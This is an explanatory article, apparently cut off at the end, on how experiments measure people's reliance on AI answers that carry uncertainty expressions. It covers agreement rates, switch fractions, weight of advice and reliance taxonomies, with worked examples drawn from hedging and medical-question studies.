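# Measuring reliance and ecological validity in experiments on AI uncertainty communication

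## What do these experiments try to find out, and how are they set up?

Experiments on AI uncertainty communication examine how people act on an AI system's answer when the system signals how sure it is. This signal, called an uncertainty expression, may be a phrase, a number or a highlighted word. Phrases that signal doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", are called hedges. In a typical experiment, participants work through a series of questions, see an assistant's answer to each and decide whether to use it. The researchers vary the wording and count how often participants use the answer. Most of the early experiments tested the wording of 2023 models, so their results may not apply to current assistants.

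Developers have a practical reason to want such expressions. Language models make mistakes, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, so a user without a warning has little reason to check. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, listed expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, a change it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a comparable document,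 *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its reasoning that as AIs become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what they say. The honesty standards he lists include being "calibrated".

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 percent of the answers it labels "70 percent sure" should be correct. Researchers can check this without human participants by comparing the system's stated confidence with how often its answers are correct. But this check doesn't measure how people respond to the stated confidence. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) argues that calibrated wording can still lead people into risky behavior, and that researchers should therefore measure that behavior.

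The paper's own experiments support this view. Participants played a trivia game in which they saw a question and the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", with the answer hidden. They could rely on the agent or say that they would look the answer up later. They earned points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for choosing to look it up. The phrases came from nine models of the period, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Participants relied less on a moderately confident phrase ("I believe it's...") when the agent usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded doubtful. Checking the phrase only against the answers would not have revealed this difference.

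### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the observable use of an AI system's answer in one's own answer or action, while trust is an attitude toward the system. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, take this distinction from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they ask people about it, usually with a questionnaire whose items they combine into a score. They measure reliance by looking at what the person did.

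Trust and reliance don't always go together. An employee whose company has put all its travel rules behind a chatbot may think poorly of the chatbot but use its answers anyway, because there is nowhere else to look. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point to this sort of case in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, and *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses it as "reliance without trust". The employee would rate the chatbot low on a trust questionnaire, while a record of their behavior would show almost complete reliance. Conversely, a person may think well of an assistant but still do the sums alone because they are confident in their own arithmetic. In experimental work from 2003 by Mary Dzindolet and others, cited by Scharowski and colleagues, participants rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were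 equally likely to rely on all of them.

Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats how far a person moves toward advice as "a behavioural measure of trust". Scharowski and colleagues show why the distinction matters by comparing two experiments on whether explaining an AI system's output makes people trust it more. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan found that people followed the machine's prediction more often when they were given explanations. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a survey scale and found that explanations made no difference. Calling both measures "trust" makes these results look contradictory when they may not be.

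For studying uncertainty expressions, behavior is a better measure than ratings, because a wrong answer does harm when somebody acts on it. Ratings can still help explain why people acted as they did, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review also collected some kind of self-report.

### Overreliance and underreliance

There is no agreed rate at which people should accept AI answers, as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) points out, so researchers usually start from whether the AI's answer was right. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer from the AI, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) applies the same definitions to advice from language models.

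Suppose an assistant answers ten questions, seven correctly and three incorrectly, and Ana accepts all ten answers. She has overrelied three times and never underrelied. Now suppose the assistant puts "I'm not sure, but" in front of the three wrong answers and one of the right ones. If Ana rejects only those four, she no longer overrelies, but she underrelies once. This is roughly what a developer hopes for. If the assistant had hedged all ten answers, the phrase would not have helped her tell which were wrong, and she might simply have rejected more answers, both right and wrong.

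A drop in total reliance can therefore mean less overreliance, more underreliance, or both, so an experiment has to count the two errors separately to find out what a hedge did. Many do not. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 experiments reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. When underreliance isn't reported, a design that only makes people rely on the AI less can more easily look like a success. Appropriate reliance broadly means relying on the AI when one should and not otherwise, though researchers disagree about what "should" means when nobody can know in advance which answers are wrong.

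### The judge-advisor set-up

The basic procedure comes from psychological research on advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. It goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. An advisor offers an opinion, but another person, the judge, makes the decision. Often the task is to estimate a quantity, such as the year the Suez Canal opened or a stranger's weight from a photograph. The judge writes down an estimate, sees the advisor's estimate and may then revise. The researchers record how far the judge moved toward the advice.

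*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets of this kind, with 17,296 participants. On average, judges moved 32 percent of the way toward an advisor whose description suggested poor advice, 37 percent toward one with a neutral description and 48 percent toward one whose description suggested good advice. The average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than one alone, so moving about halfway would often be sensible. People tend to move less than that, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

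In the early studies, the advisors were other people. Later researchers replaced them with algorithms, and this design is still in use. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, used it to compare advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. An uncertainty expression plays a role similar to the description of the advisor in the older studies, but it applies to a single answer rather than to all of the advisor's advice, so it can help the judge tell good advice from bad when both come from the same source.

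Experiments with AI advice come in two main forms. In a two-answer design, participants answer alone, see the AI's answer and may then revise their own. In a one-answer design, they see the AI's answer first and answer once. Raees and Papangelis counted 20 experiments with the two-answer design and 4 with the one-answer design, and some papers used both. Researchers like the two-answer design because comparing the two answers shows whether the AI changed a participant's mind. The one-answer design looks more like what people do when they ask a chatbot something they don't know, but it doesn't show what they would have answered without the AI. Zhou and colleagues' trivia game fits neither design, because participants never gave an answer of their own and only chose whether to rely on the agent.

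### Comparing groups, and comparing people with themselves

Experiments are needed because companies' records of real conversations can't show whether hedging itself changes how much people rely on an answer. Suppose the records showed that people used hedged answers less often than plain ones. The hedging might be the reason, but the assistant probably hedged on the harder questions, and people may have been warier of those questions whatever the wording.

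An experimenter can show participants the same answers to the same questions, randomly assigning some to see them with a hedge and others without one. Given enough people, the groups will be about equal in knowledge, patience and opinion of AI, so if one group relies on the answers clearly less than the other, the hedge is the likely cause. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) write that laboratory research on advice generally aims to establish what causes what by manipulating one thing under controlled conditions.

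The alternative is to show each participant both versions and compare that person's responses. Zhou and colleagues chose this design because each person is fairly consistent in how they read an uncertainty expression like "likely", but different people can read it very differently. Averaging out those differences would have required thousands of participants. The researchers recruited 50 for each experiment, had everyone play with more than one agent in random order, and compared each person's results across agents. The drawback is that meeting several agents in one sitting encourages people to compare them, whereas someone who uses one assistant all year might never notice the contrast that the experiment depends on.

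The effects an experiment can establish also depend on what the researchers varied. In one of these experiments, half of an agent's replies began with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", which raised reliance by about 1.7 percent on average. Reliance also differed by 30 percent between participants who differed in how competent they found the greeting agent, but the researchers had not assigned those impressions. People who like an agent may well rate it as competent and rely on it for the same reason. The 30 percent difference is therefore an association, not an estimate of how much reliance would rise if an assistant were made to sound competent.

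### Construct, external and ecological validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Even a well-run experiment can lack it, for example by counting how often people follow a machine and calling the result "trust", or by treating a statement of intent as behavior. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* measured "intended reliance", meaning participants' stated willingness to rely on a system for later tasks, and separated this from accepting actual recommendations, a distinction that some readers may miss.

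External validity is how far a finding holds for other people, tasks, settings and outcomes. Ecological validity, as most researchers now use the term, is how closely a study's tasks, people and setting resemble the ones it is meant to tell us about. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* gives a usable checklist from research on hearing: the participants should represent the people of interest, the conditions should represent the actual conditions, and the task should prompt thinking similar to that in the real situation. Neither kind of validity guarantees the other. People might react to hedges in a bare trivia game the same way they do everywhere else, while a result from a faithful copy of one hospital's software might hold only in that hospital.

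Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace the term "ecological validity" to Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, who used it in a different sense, for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the state of an object in the world. For example, the size of an image on the retina is a partly reliable cue to an object's distance. In Brunswik's sense, the ecological validity of a hedge such as "I'm not sure" is how well it correlates with the answer being wrong, which is close to what AI researchers study as calibration.

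Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for the idea that an experiment should fairly sample the situations it is about. According to *Keep it real*, he accused psychologists of a "double standard" because they sampled people to generalize to a population but generally did not sample tasks and materials in the same way. The criticism applies to an experiment with several hundred participants and a few dozen questions hand-picked by the researchers. Later writers merged representative design with ecological validity, and "ecological validity" came to mean resemblance to the "real world".

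Holleman and colleagues think the modern term "ecological validity" does more harm than good, because critics can use it to dismiss almost any experiment without saying what is missing. They cite Wesley Mills's objection to Edward Thorndike's experiments, in which hungry cats had to work out how to escape from a box. Mills argued that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without identifying a concrete fault in them. Holleman and colleagues want researchers to name the particular context they care about instead. That is sound advice for research on AI assistants, since "everyday use" includes both a student checking a date and a patient asking about a dose, and a study can resemble one without resembling the other.

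Most research on advice has been done in the laboratory. Of the 143 articles that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, 81.8 percent used laboratory experiments and 22.4 percent used field data. In the typical laboratory study, people receive unsolicited advice from an anonymous source and decide within minutes, and often the only consequence is an immediate payment. In the organizations that field researchers studied, the advisor and the decision maker usually knew each other, a decision could take months, and a bad one could damage someone's reputation. A person using an AI assistant on their phone doesn't fit either setting very well. They choose when to ask, they remember how the assistant did last time, and they live with the result. So even if a hedge makes participants in a short study reject more wrong answers, it may not make that person stop and check after they have seen it a hundred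 times.

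## What does it show when a participant gives the same answer as the AI?

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems at once, calls this the "agreement fraction" and also reports the switch fraction, which measures how often people dropped their own first answer for the AI's. Researchers can calculate an agreement rate even when participants give only one answer. But people can match the AI without relying on it. Someone who already knows the answer will agree with any AI that gets it right, and on a yes-or-no question someone who flips a coin will agree about half the time.

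### An experiment with medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, used the agreement rate to test whether hedges in an AI search engine's answers make people more careful. In September 2023 they recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid jobs. They excluded more than a third of the responses for poor quality, which left 404 participants. Each had answered eight yes-or-no medical questions for a flat $5. One question was whether the US Food and Drug Administration had approved spironolactone for treating acne. The researchers picked questions that most people couldn't answer from memory and that popular search engines didn't answer outright. Participants could look things up wherever they liked.

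For each question, three groups saw an answer attributed to a fictional "AI system A". The researchers had collected the answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and lightly edited them. Four of the eight were wrong. The one on spironolactone, for example, began with "Yes" and came with four links, but the agency has not approved the drug for acne. One group saw the answers without hedges. Another saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", on half of the answers, and the third saw impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like", also on half. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. The no-AI group saw only the questions and was not told about the AI.

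| Group | Participants | Agreement with the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and between questions. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges, and they got more answers right. Both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. The no-AI group had the highest accuracy, although the researchers tested its difference only from the group that saw no hedges.

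### What people would have answered anyway

The no-AI group gave the same answer as the AI 58.4 percent of the time without seeing its answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement "does not capture reliance or trust directly", and this figure shows roughly how large the problem is. Out of every 100 answers from people who saw the AI's answers without hedges, about 81 matched the AI's, but about 58 would probably have matched anyway, so seeing the AI accounts for only the remaining 22 or 23.

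Accidental agreement is common with yes-or-no questions. In this experiment, a participant who got everything right would have agreed with the AI half the time, because the AI was right half the time. Someone who answered "yes" to every question would also have agreed half the time. An agreement rate of 50 percent could therefore come from someone who knew every answer or from someone who wasn't reading the questions.

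Researchers can compare ways of showing uncertainty without a no-AI group. If participants are randomly assigned and everyone gets the same questions, answers that would have matched the AI's anyway should be about equally common in each group. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) did not include a group without AI. Its 192 participants answered medical questions from the same source as Kim and colleagues' questions. They agreed with 67.4 percent of the AI's answers when they saw no uncertainty information, and with 73.0 percent when the display highlighted the individual words the model was least sure of. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer made no significant difference. The highlighting is the likely cause of the rise, although we don't know how many answers would have matched without the AI.

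The no-AI group does help in judging how big an effect is. If seeing the AI added only about 22 points of agreement, the fall from 80.9 to 74.8 percent means that first-person hedges removed roughly a quarter of that gain, even though they appeared on only half of the answers. This fraction is rough because the margins of error on all of these percentages are wide.

### Right and wrong answers

The baseline matters even more when researchers separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants who saw the AI's answers without hedges were 88.5 percent accurate when the AI was right and 33.0 percent accurate when it was wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so they agreed with 88.5 percent of the AI's right answers and 67.0 percent of its wrong ones. The no-AI group was 77.9 percent accurate on the questions the AI got right and 64.7 percent accurate on those it got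 wrong, so it matched 77.9 percent of the AI's right answers and 35.3 percent of its wrong ones. Seeing the AI therefore added about 11 points of agreement on right answers and about 32 points on wrong ones, even though the first group's agreement rates alone suggest that participants could partly tell which answers were wrong.

Few people in the no-AI group disagreed with the AI's right answers, so agreement with those answers had little room to rise. The larger rise for wrong answers therefore doesn't show that people found them more convincing. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) allows for this by taking, for each case, the share of people without AI who disagreed with the AI's answer, and then calculating how much of that disagreement disappears among people who saw the advice. Applied roughly to Kim and colleagues' averages, the method gives 10.6 points out of a possible 22.1 for right answers,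 or 48 percent, and 31.7 out of a possible 64.7 for wrong answers, or 49 percent. About half of the people who would otherwise have disagreed ended up with the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The exact numbers are unreliable because there were only eight questions, but they suggest that participants who saw plain answers were not very good at spotting the wrong ones, which the raw agreement rates would have hidden.

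A later experiment by an overlapping team produced the opposite pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. When Theta's answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed with 67.2 percent of the right ones and 78.2 percent of the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this result to their choice of questions and don't expect it to hold generally. They had deliberately kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. One was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. Echidnas also lay eggs, so the answer is no, but many people would say yes without any help from an AI.

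### Is the AI making people less accurate?

In the 2024 experiment, people were about 10 percentage points less accurate with the plain AI answers than without them. This result depends heavily on the AI being wrong half the time, which the researchers arranged so that they could study right and wrong answers equally well. Access to the AI raised accuracy by about 11 points on questions it got right and lowered it by about 32 points on questions it got wrong. If those effects stayed the same, an AI that was right on about 75 percent of questions would leave overall accuracy unchanged, and one that was right on 90 percent would raise it by about 6 points. The effects would probably change somewhat, since people may accept more answers from a system that they find reliable, but "people do better without AI" is still not a safe summary of the experiment. The 2025 paper describes its own AI's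 accuracy, also 50 percent, as significantly worse than the state of the art at the time.

Participants in the no-AI group reported using their own internet search for 92.9 percent of their answers, compared with 19.1 percent among those who saw the AI's answers without hedges. The experiment therefore compared AI answers with ordinary web searching, which worked fairly well. As a result, the difference in agreement between the groups understates how much people used the AI. A participant who took the right answer from the AI relied on it, even if a search would have led to the same answer. Participants who saw the AI's answers without hedges said they had based 77.3 percent of their own answers at least partly on the AI's, far more than the roughly 22 points of agreement that the AI added.

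The yes-or-no format hides another effect, because it gives people no way to say that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 percent of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6 and 3 percent. In a forced-choice study, many of those who declined would have had to guess, and some of their guesses would have matched the AI's answer by luck. The agreement rate would not have shown the main change, which was that people who would have admitted ignorance gave an answer, usually a wrong one.

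### Two ways to compare, two different verdicts

Kim and colleagues also compared answers within each group that saw hedges. Each of these participants had seen four hedged answers and four plain ones, so the researchers could check whether people agreed less with the hedged ones. The results reversed the verdict from the comparison between groups:

| Comparison | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
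|---|---|---|
| Whole group against the group without hedges | 74.8% against 80.9%, significant | 77.6% against 80.9%, not significant |
| Hedged answers against plain answers in the same group | 73.4% against 79.5%, not significant | 70.9% against 84.7%, significant |

The second row suggests that the impersonal version of a hedge works better, although the first row alone would suggest that a hedge needs the word "I" to work.

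The two comparisons measure different things. The comparison between groups covers all eight answers, including the four that carried no hedge. Participants in the impersonal group agreed with those plain answers 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 percent in the group that never saw a hedge. The difference may be due to chance, or a plain answer may look more certain when other answers from the same system are hedged, much as participants in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game judged a phrase by how the agent usually spoke. If so, the hedges lowered agreement with the hedged answers but raised it with the plain ones, and the two changes partly canceled out in the group's average.

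The comparison between groups is more useful to a developer deciding whether to add hedges to a product, because it includes any side effects on the answers without hedges. The comparison within the group is more useful to someone who wants to know whether people treat a hedged answer differently from the answers around it. Neither comparison shows whether "I'm not sure" lowers agreement more than "It's not clear". That requires comparing the two hedge groups directly, and when the researchers did so, they found no significant difference in agreement. The experiment gives decent evidence that hedges lower agreement, but little evidence about whether one wording lowers it more than the other.

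### What people say they checked

Agreement with the AI doesn't show how a participant reached their answer. Two people may accept the same answer, one after reading the sources and the other after a glance. Kim and colleagues therefore recorded whether participants clicked on the links in the AI's answers and asked what they based each final answer on, with "your own reading of the linked sources" among the options.

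The statistical model estimated that participants in the three AI groups clicked on a link for 2.7 to 7.2 percent of answers but reported reading the linked sources for 74.7 to 85.5 percent. Much of this gap comes from the model. The raw averages were closer together, at 30.6 to 34.9 percent for clicks and 64.2 to 71.6 percent for reported reading. People differed enormously in how much they clicked. In the group with impersonal hedges, 50 of the 94 participants never clicked on a link, while 17 clicked on at least one for every question. When a group is this divided, the model's estimate is probably closer to the behavior of a typical person, who clicks on almost nothing, while the raw average includes the few who click for every question.

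Even in the raw data, people reported reading the sources about twice as often as they clicked on them. Some may have exaggerated, and others may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. One participant said that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right. That is a kind of checking, but a weak one when the AI system has picked the links.

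Participants in the experiment reported doing their own internet search more often after a first-person hedge (34.1 percent of answers) than after a plain answer (23.0 percent), and several wrote that the hedges had prompted them to click on the links. But according to the click records, neither hedge group clicked significantly more often when the answer was hedged. People may have responded to hedges by searching for themselves and ignoring the links, but the researchers didn't record searches, so the evidence that hedges led to more checking rests on what people said they did.

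In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) criticize the self-reports in the 2024 experiment as noisy. They instead used a browser extension to log the web addresses that their 199 participants visited, and also found that some people always checked and others never did. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of 308 participants never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked in every task that offered one. The setting seems to matter too. The same team had earlier asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, and the rate of clicking on sources was 63.8 percent in those sessions, compared with 25.8 percent in the online experiment. The tasks differed, but having to describe what they were doing may well have led people to check more.

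Other studies also suggest that people check sources less often than they say they do. Participants in the survey and interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) stressed the importance of sources and often said that they reviewed them, but some admitted that clicking through can feel like too much effort. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several AI chat systems in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest figures, with people hovering about 22 percent of the time and clicking about 12 percent. Participants were still satisfied with the answers.

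Self-reports are sometimes more accurate than this. Villavicencio and colleagues put a search panel next to the AI's answers and logged its use. In their group without uncertainty information, people said they had used the links for about half of the answers, and the logs showed clicks for 55.7 percent. When the display gave an uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning, link clicking fell to 31.8 percent and web searching fell from 34.2 to 24.7 percent. Agreement barely changed, so measuring it alone would have missed this drop in checking. The researchers suspect that participants treated the detailed scores as a substitute for checking.

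### Whether trust ratings moved too

At the end of the 2024 experiment, participants who had seen the AI rated it from 1 to 5 on two trust scales. One covered trust beliefs, such as whether the system was competent and honest. The other covered trust intentions, such as whether they would feel comfortable acting on its information. First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI and also lowered trust intentions, from 3.25 without hedges to 2.91. With impersonal hedges, trust intentions were 3.36, slightly higher than without hedges and significantly higher than with first-person hedges. Trust beliefs hardly varied, at 3.90 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones. Had the researchers used only the beliefs scale, they would have concluded that hedging made no difference to trust. Similarly, Villavicencio and colleagues found that word highlighting raised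 agreement without significantly changing how people rated the system afterward.

One likely reason is that these questionnaires ask about the whole system after the task, while a hedge concerns a single answer. Kim and colleagues also asked participants, for each question, how confident they were in the AI's answer. Both groups that saw hedges reported less confidence in hedged answers than in plain ones. This included the impersonal group, whose overall trust in the system had not fallen.

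## What does asking for an answer before and after the advice add?

When participants answer both before and after seeing the AI's answer, researchers can set aside the questions on which they already agreed with the AI. On the remaining questions, a final answer that matches the AI's means that the participant changed their mind. The no-AI group in Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment showed roughly how many answers would have matched the AI's anyway, but only for the group as a whole. A first answer shows this for each participant on each question.

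### Measuring a change of mind

The simplest measure of such changes is the switch fraction:

switch fraction = initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

Suppose Ben answers 40 questions. His first answer matches the assistant's on 30 of them, and he switches to the assistant's answer on 4 of the other 10. His agreement rate is 85 percent, but his switch fraction is only 40 percent.

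When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way toward the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1850, sees the advice "1870" and settles on 1860 has moved 10 of the 20 years, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints this fraction upside down.)

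If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports an average weight of 0.51 after excluding these cases. The average also depends on how far the advice is from people's first estimates. According to earlier research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice more when it is farther from their first estimate, although clinicians in one study moved toward an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed. Two experiments can therefore produce different weights only because one AI's estimates were closer to participants' first estimates.

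On a yes-or-no question, people either keep their answer or switch, so the weight of advice is always 0 or 1 and its average equals the switch fraction. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, consider the weight of advice informative only for numerical decisions.

### Was the change an improvement?

A person who drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one raises the switch fraction exactly as much as a person who drops a right answer for a wrong one. To separate the two, researchers need to know which answers were correct. One measure that uses this information is accuracy after initial disagreement:

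accuracy after initial disagreement = correct final answers following an initial disagreement ÷ all initial disagreements

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures, one for right advice and one for wrong advice:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

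relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept a right answer despite the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose two people each disagree with an AI on 40 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 25 of them. Person A switches to the AI's answer on 20 of those 25 and on 3 of the other 15. Person B switches on 14 of the 25 and 9 of the 15. The table adds two more imaginary people, who each follow a fixed rule.

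| Person | Switch fraction | Accuracy after initial disagreement | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 57.5% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Always switches | 100% | 62.5% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Never switches | 0% | 37.5% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A and B switched equally often, but A mostly switched when the AI was right. B switched in 56 percent of cases where the AI was right and 60 percent of cases where it was wrong, and would have done better by always adopting the AI's answer. The last two rows show why the relative measures have to be read together, because someone who ignores the AI entirely gets a perfect score for self-reliance.

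Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how easy it is to misread one of these numbers on its own. They asked 199 people, recruited on Prolific, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half. One group saw only the AI's prediction, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 30 percent without highlighting and 39 percent with it. Relative self-reliance was 72 percent without highlighting and 69 percent with it. Only the difference in AI reliance was statistically significant, and just barely.

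Participants kept their right answers against wrong advice 72 percent of the time, so they gave them up the other 28 percent of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice (30 percent). Like person B, they barely distinguished between right and wrong advice, though they switched less often than B. Schemmer and colleagues, however, take the 72 percent as a sign that participants were good at recognizing wrong advice. The highlighting helped a little, widening the gap between the two switching rates from about 1 point to about 8. The task was hard, and even with the AI's help both groups judged only 54 to 56 percent of the reviews correctly.

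First answers can also show whether an uncertainty expression works differently depending on what the person already thought. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested this with a skin cancer screening task and found that participants' reliance on the AI varied with their initial decision. Showing them calibrated uncertainty was not enough to fix their reliance. When the researchers also presented the uncertainty as a frequency (such as a number of cases out of a hundred), participants adjusted their reliance better and showed less bias toward their initial decision, which a one-answer design could not have measured.

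Some of what looks like a response to the AI may also come from how well people think they perform. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found, in an experiment with 249 people answering logic questions, that participants who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI. Low relative AI reliance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the AI presented its answers badly.

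### Eight combinations and three sets of labels

The first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis compare three views of what to call them:

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
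| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
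| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

On the traditional view, the first answer doesn't matter. If the AI is wrong and the person ends up wrong, the person has overrelied, even if they had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, who count only the four combinations in which either the person's first answer or the AI's was right and the other was wrong. They argue that when a person and an AI give the same answer and the person keeps it, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

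The dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and others introduced in 2023, concerns how a technology influences its users and whether this influence helps or harms their decisions. In this view, "beneficial overreliance" means that a person corrects a mistake by taking the AI's right answer, though most people would call that a good use of advice.

Campagner and colleagues, including Cabitza, quantify the dominance view with measures that include dominance orientation, which is the number of changes to a right answer minus the number of changes to a wrong one, divided by all changes. If A and B changed answers only in the disagreements above, A scores (20 − 3) ÷ 23, or 0.74, and B scores (14 − 9) ÷ 23, or 0.22. B's score is positive even though B was no better than chance at choosing when to switch, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. The measure is useful for describing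 how the AI's influence affected the answers, but it doesn't measure the person's judgment.

The team applied its measures to four medical studies with 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81 percent. But in the magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) study, the odds that clinicians kept a wrong first answer despite correct advice were about seven times the odds that they adopted the advice.

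The different views also produce very different overreliance rates. Person A was initially right and the AI wrong in 15 cases, and A switched to the AI's answer in three of them, an overreliance rate of 20 percent. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix instead divides those three by all 40 initial disagreements, which gives 7.5 percent. Suppose A and the AI also made the same mistake on 10 other questions, and A kept those answers. On the traditional view, A accepted 13 of the AI's 25 wrong answers, or 52 percent. Before comparing overreliance rates from two papers, a reader has to check what each paper divided by.

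### Which measures do researchers use?

Raees and Papangelis's review, from April 2026, covers 22 studies published between 2020 and 2025, nearly all with the two-answer design. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The number of studies that used each measure was as follows:

| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
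| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 (the review's own list names only 7) |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

These numbers come only from studies that measured appropriate reliance in some form, so they don't describe research on AI advice in general. The reviewers excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Their selection rule favored the two-answer design because the two relative measures require a first answer. Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment on hedges, which asked for only one answer, is not among the 22 studies.

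### Few cases to count

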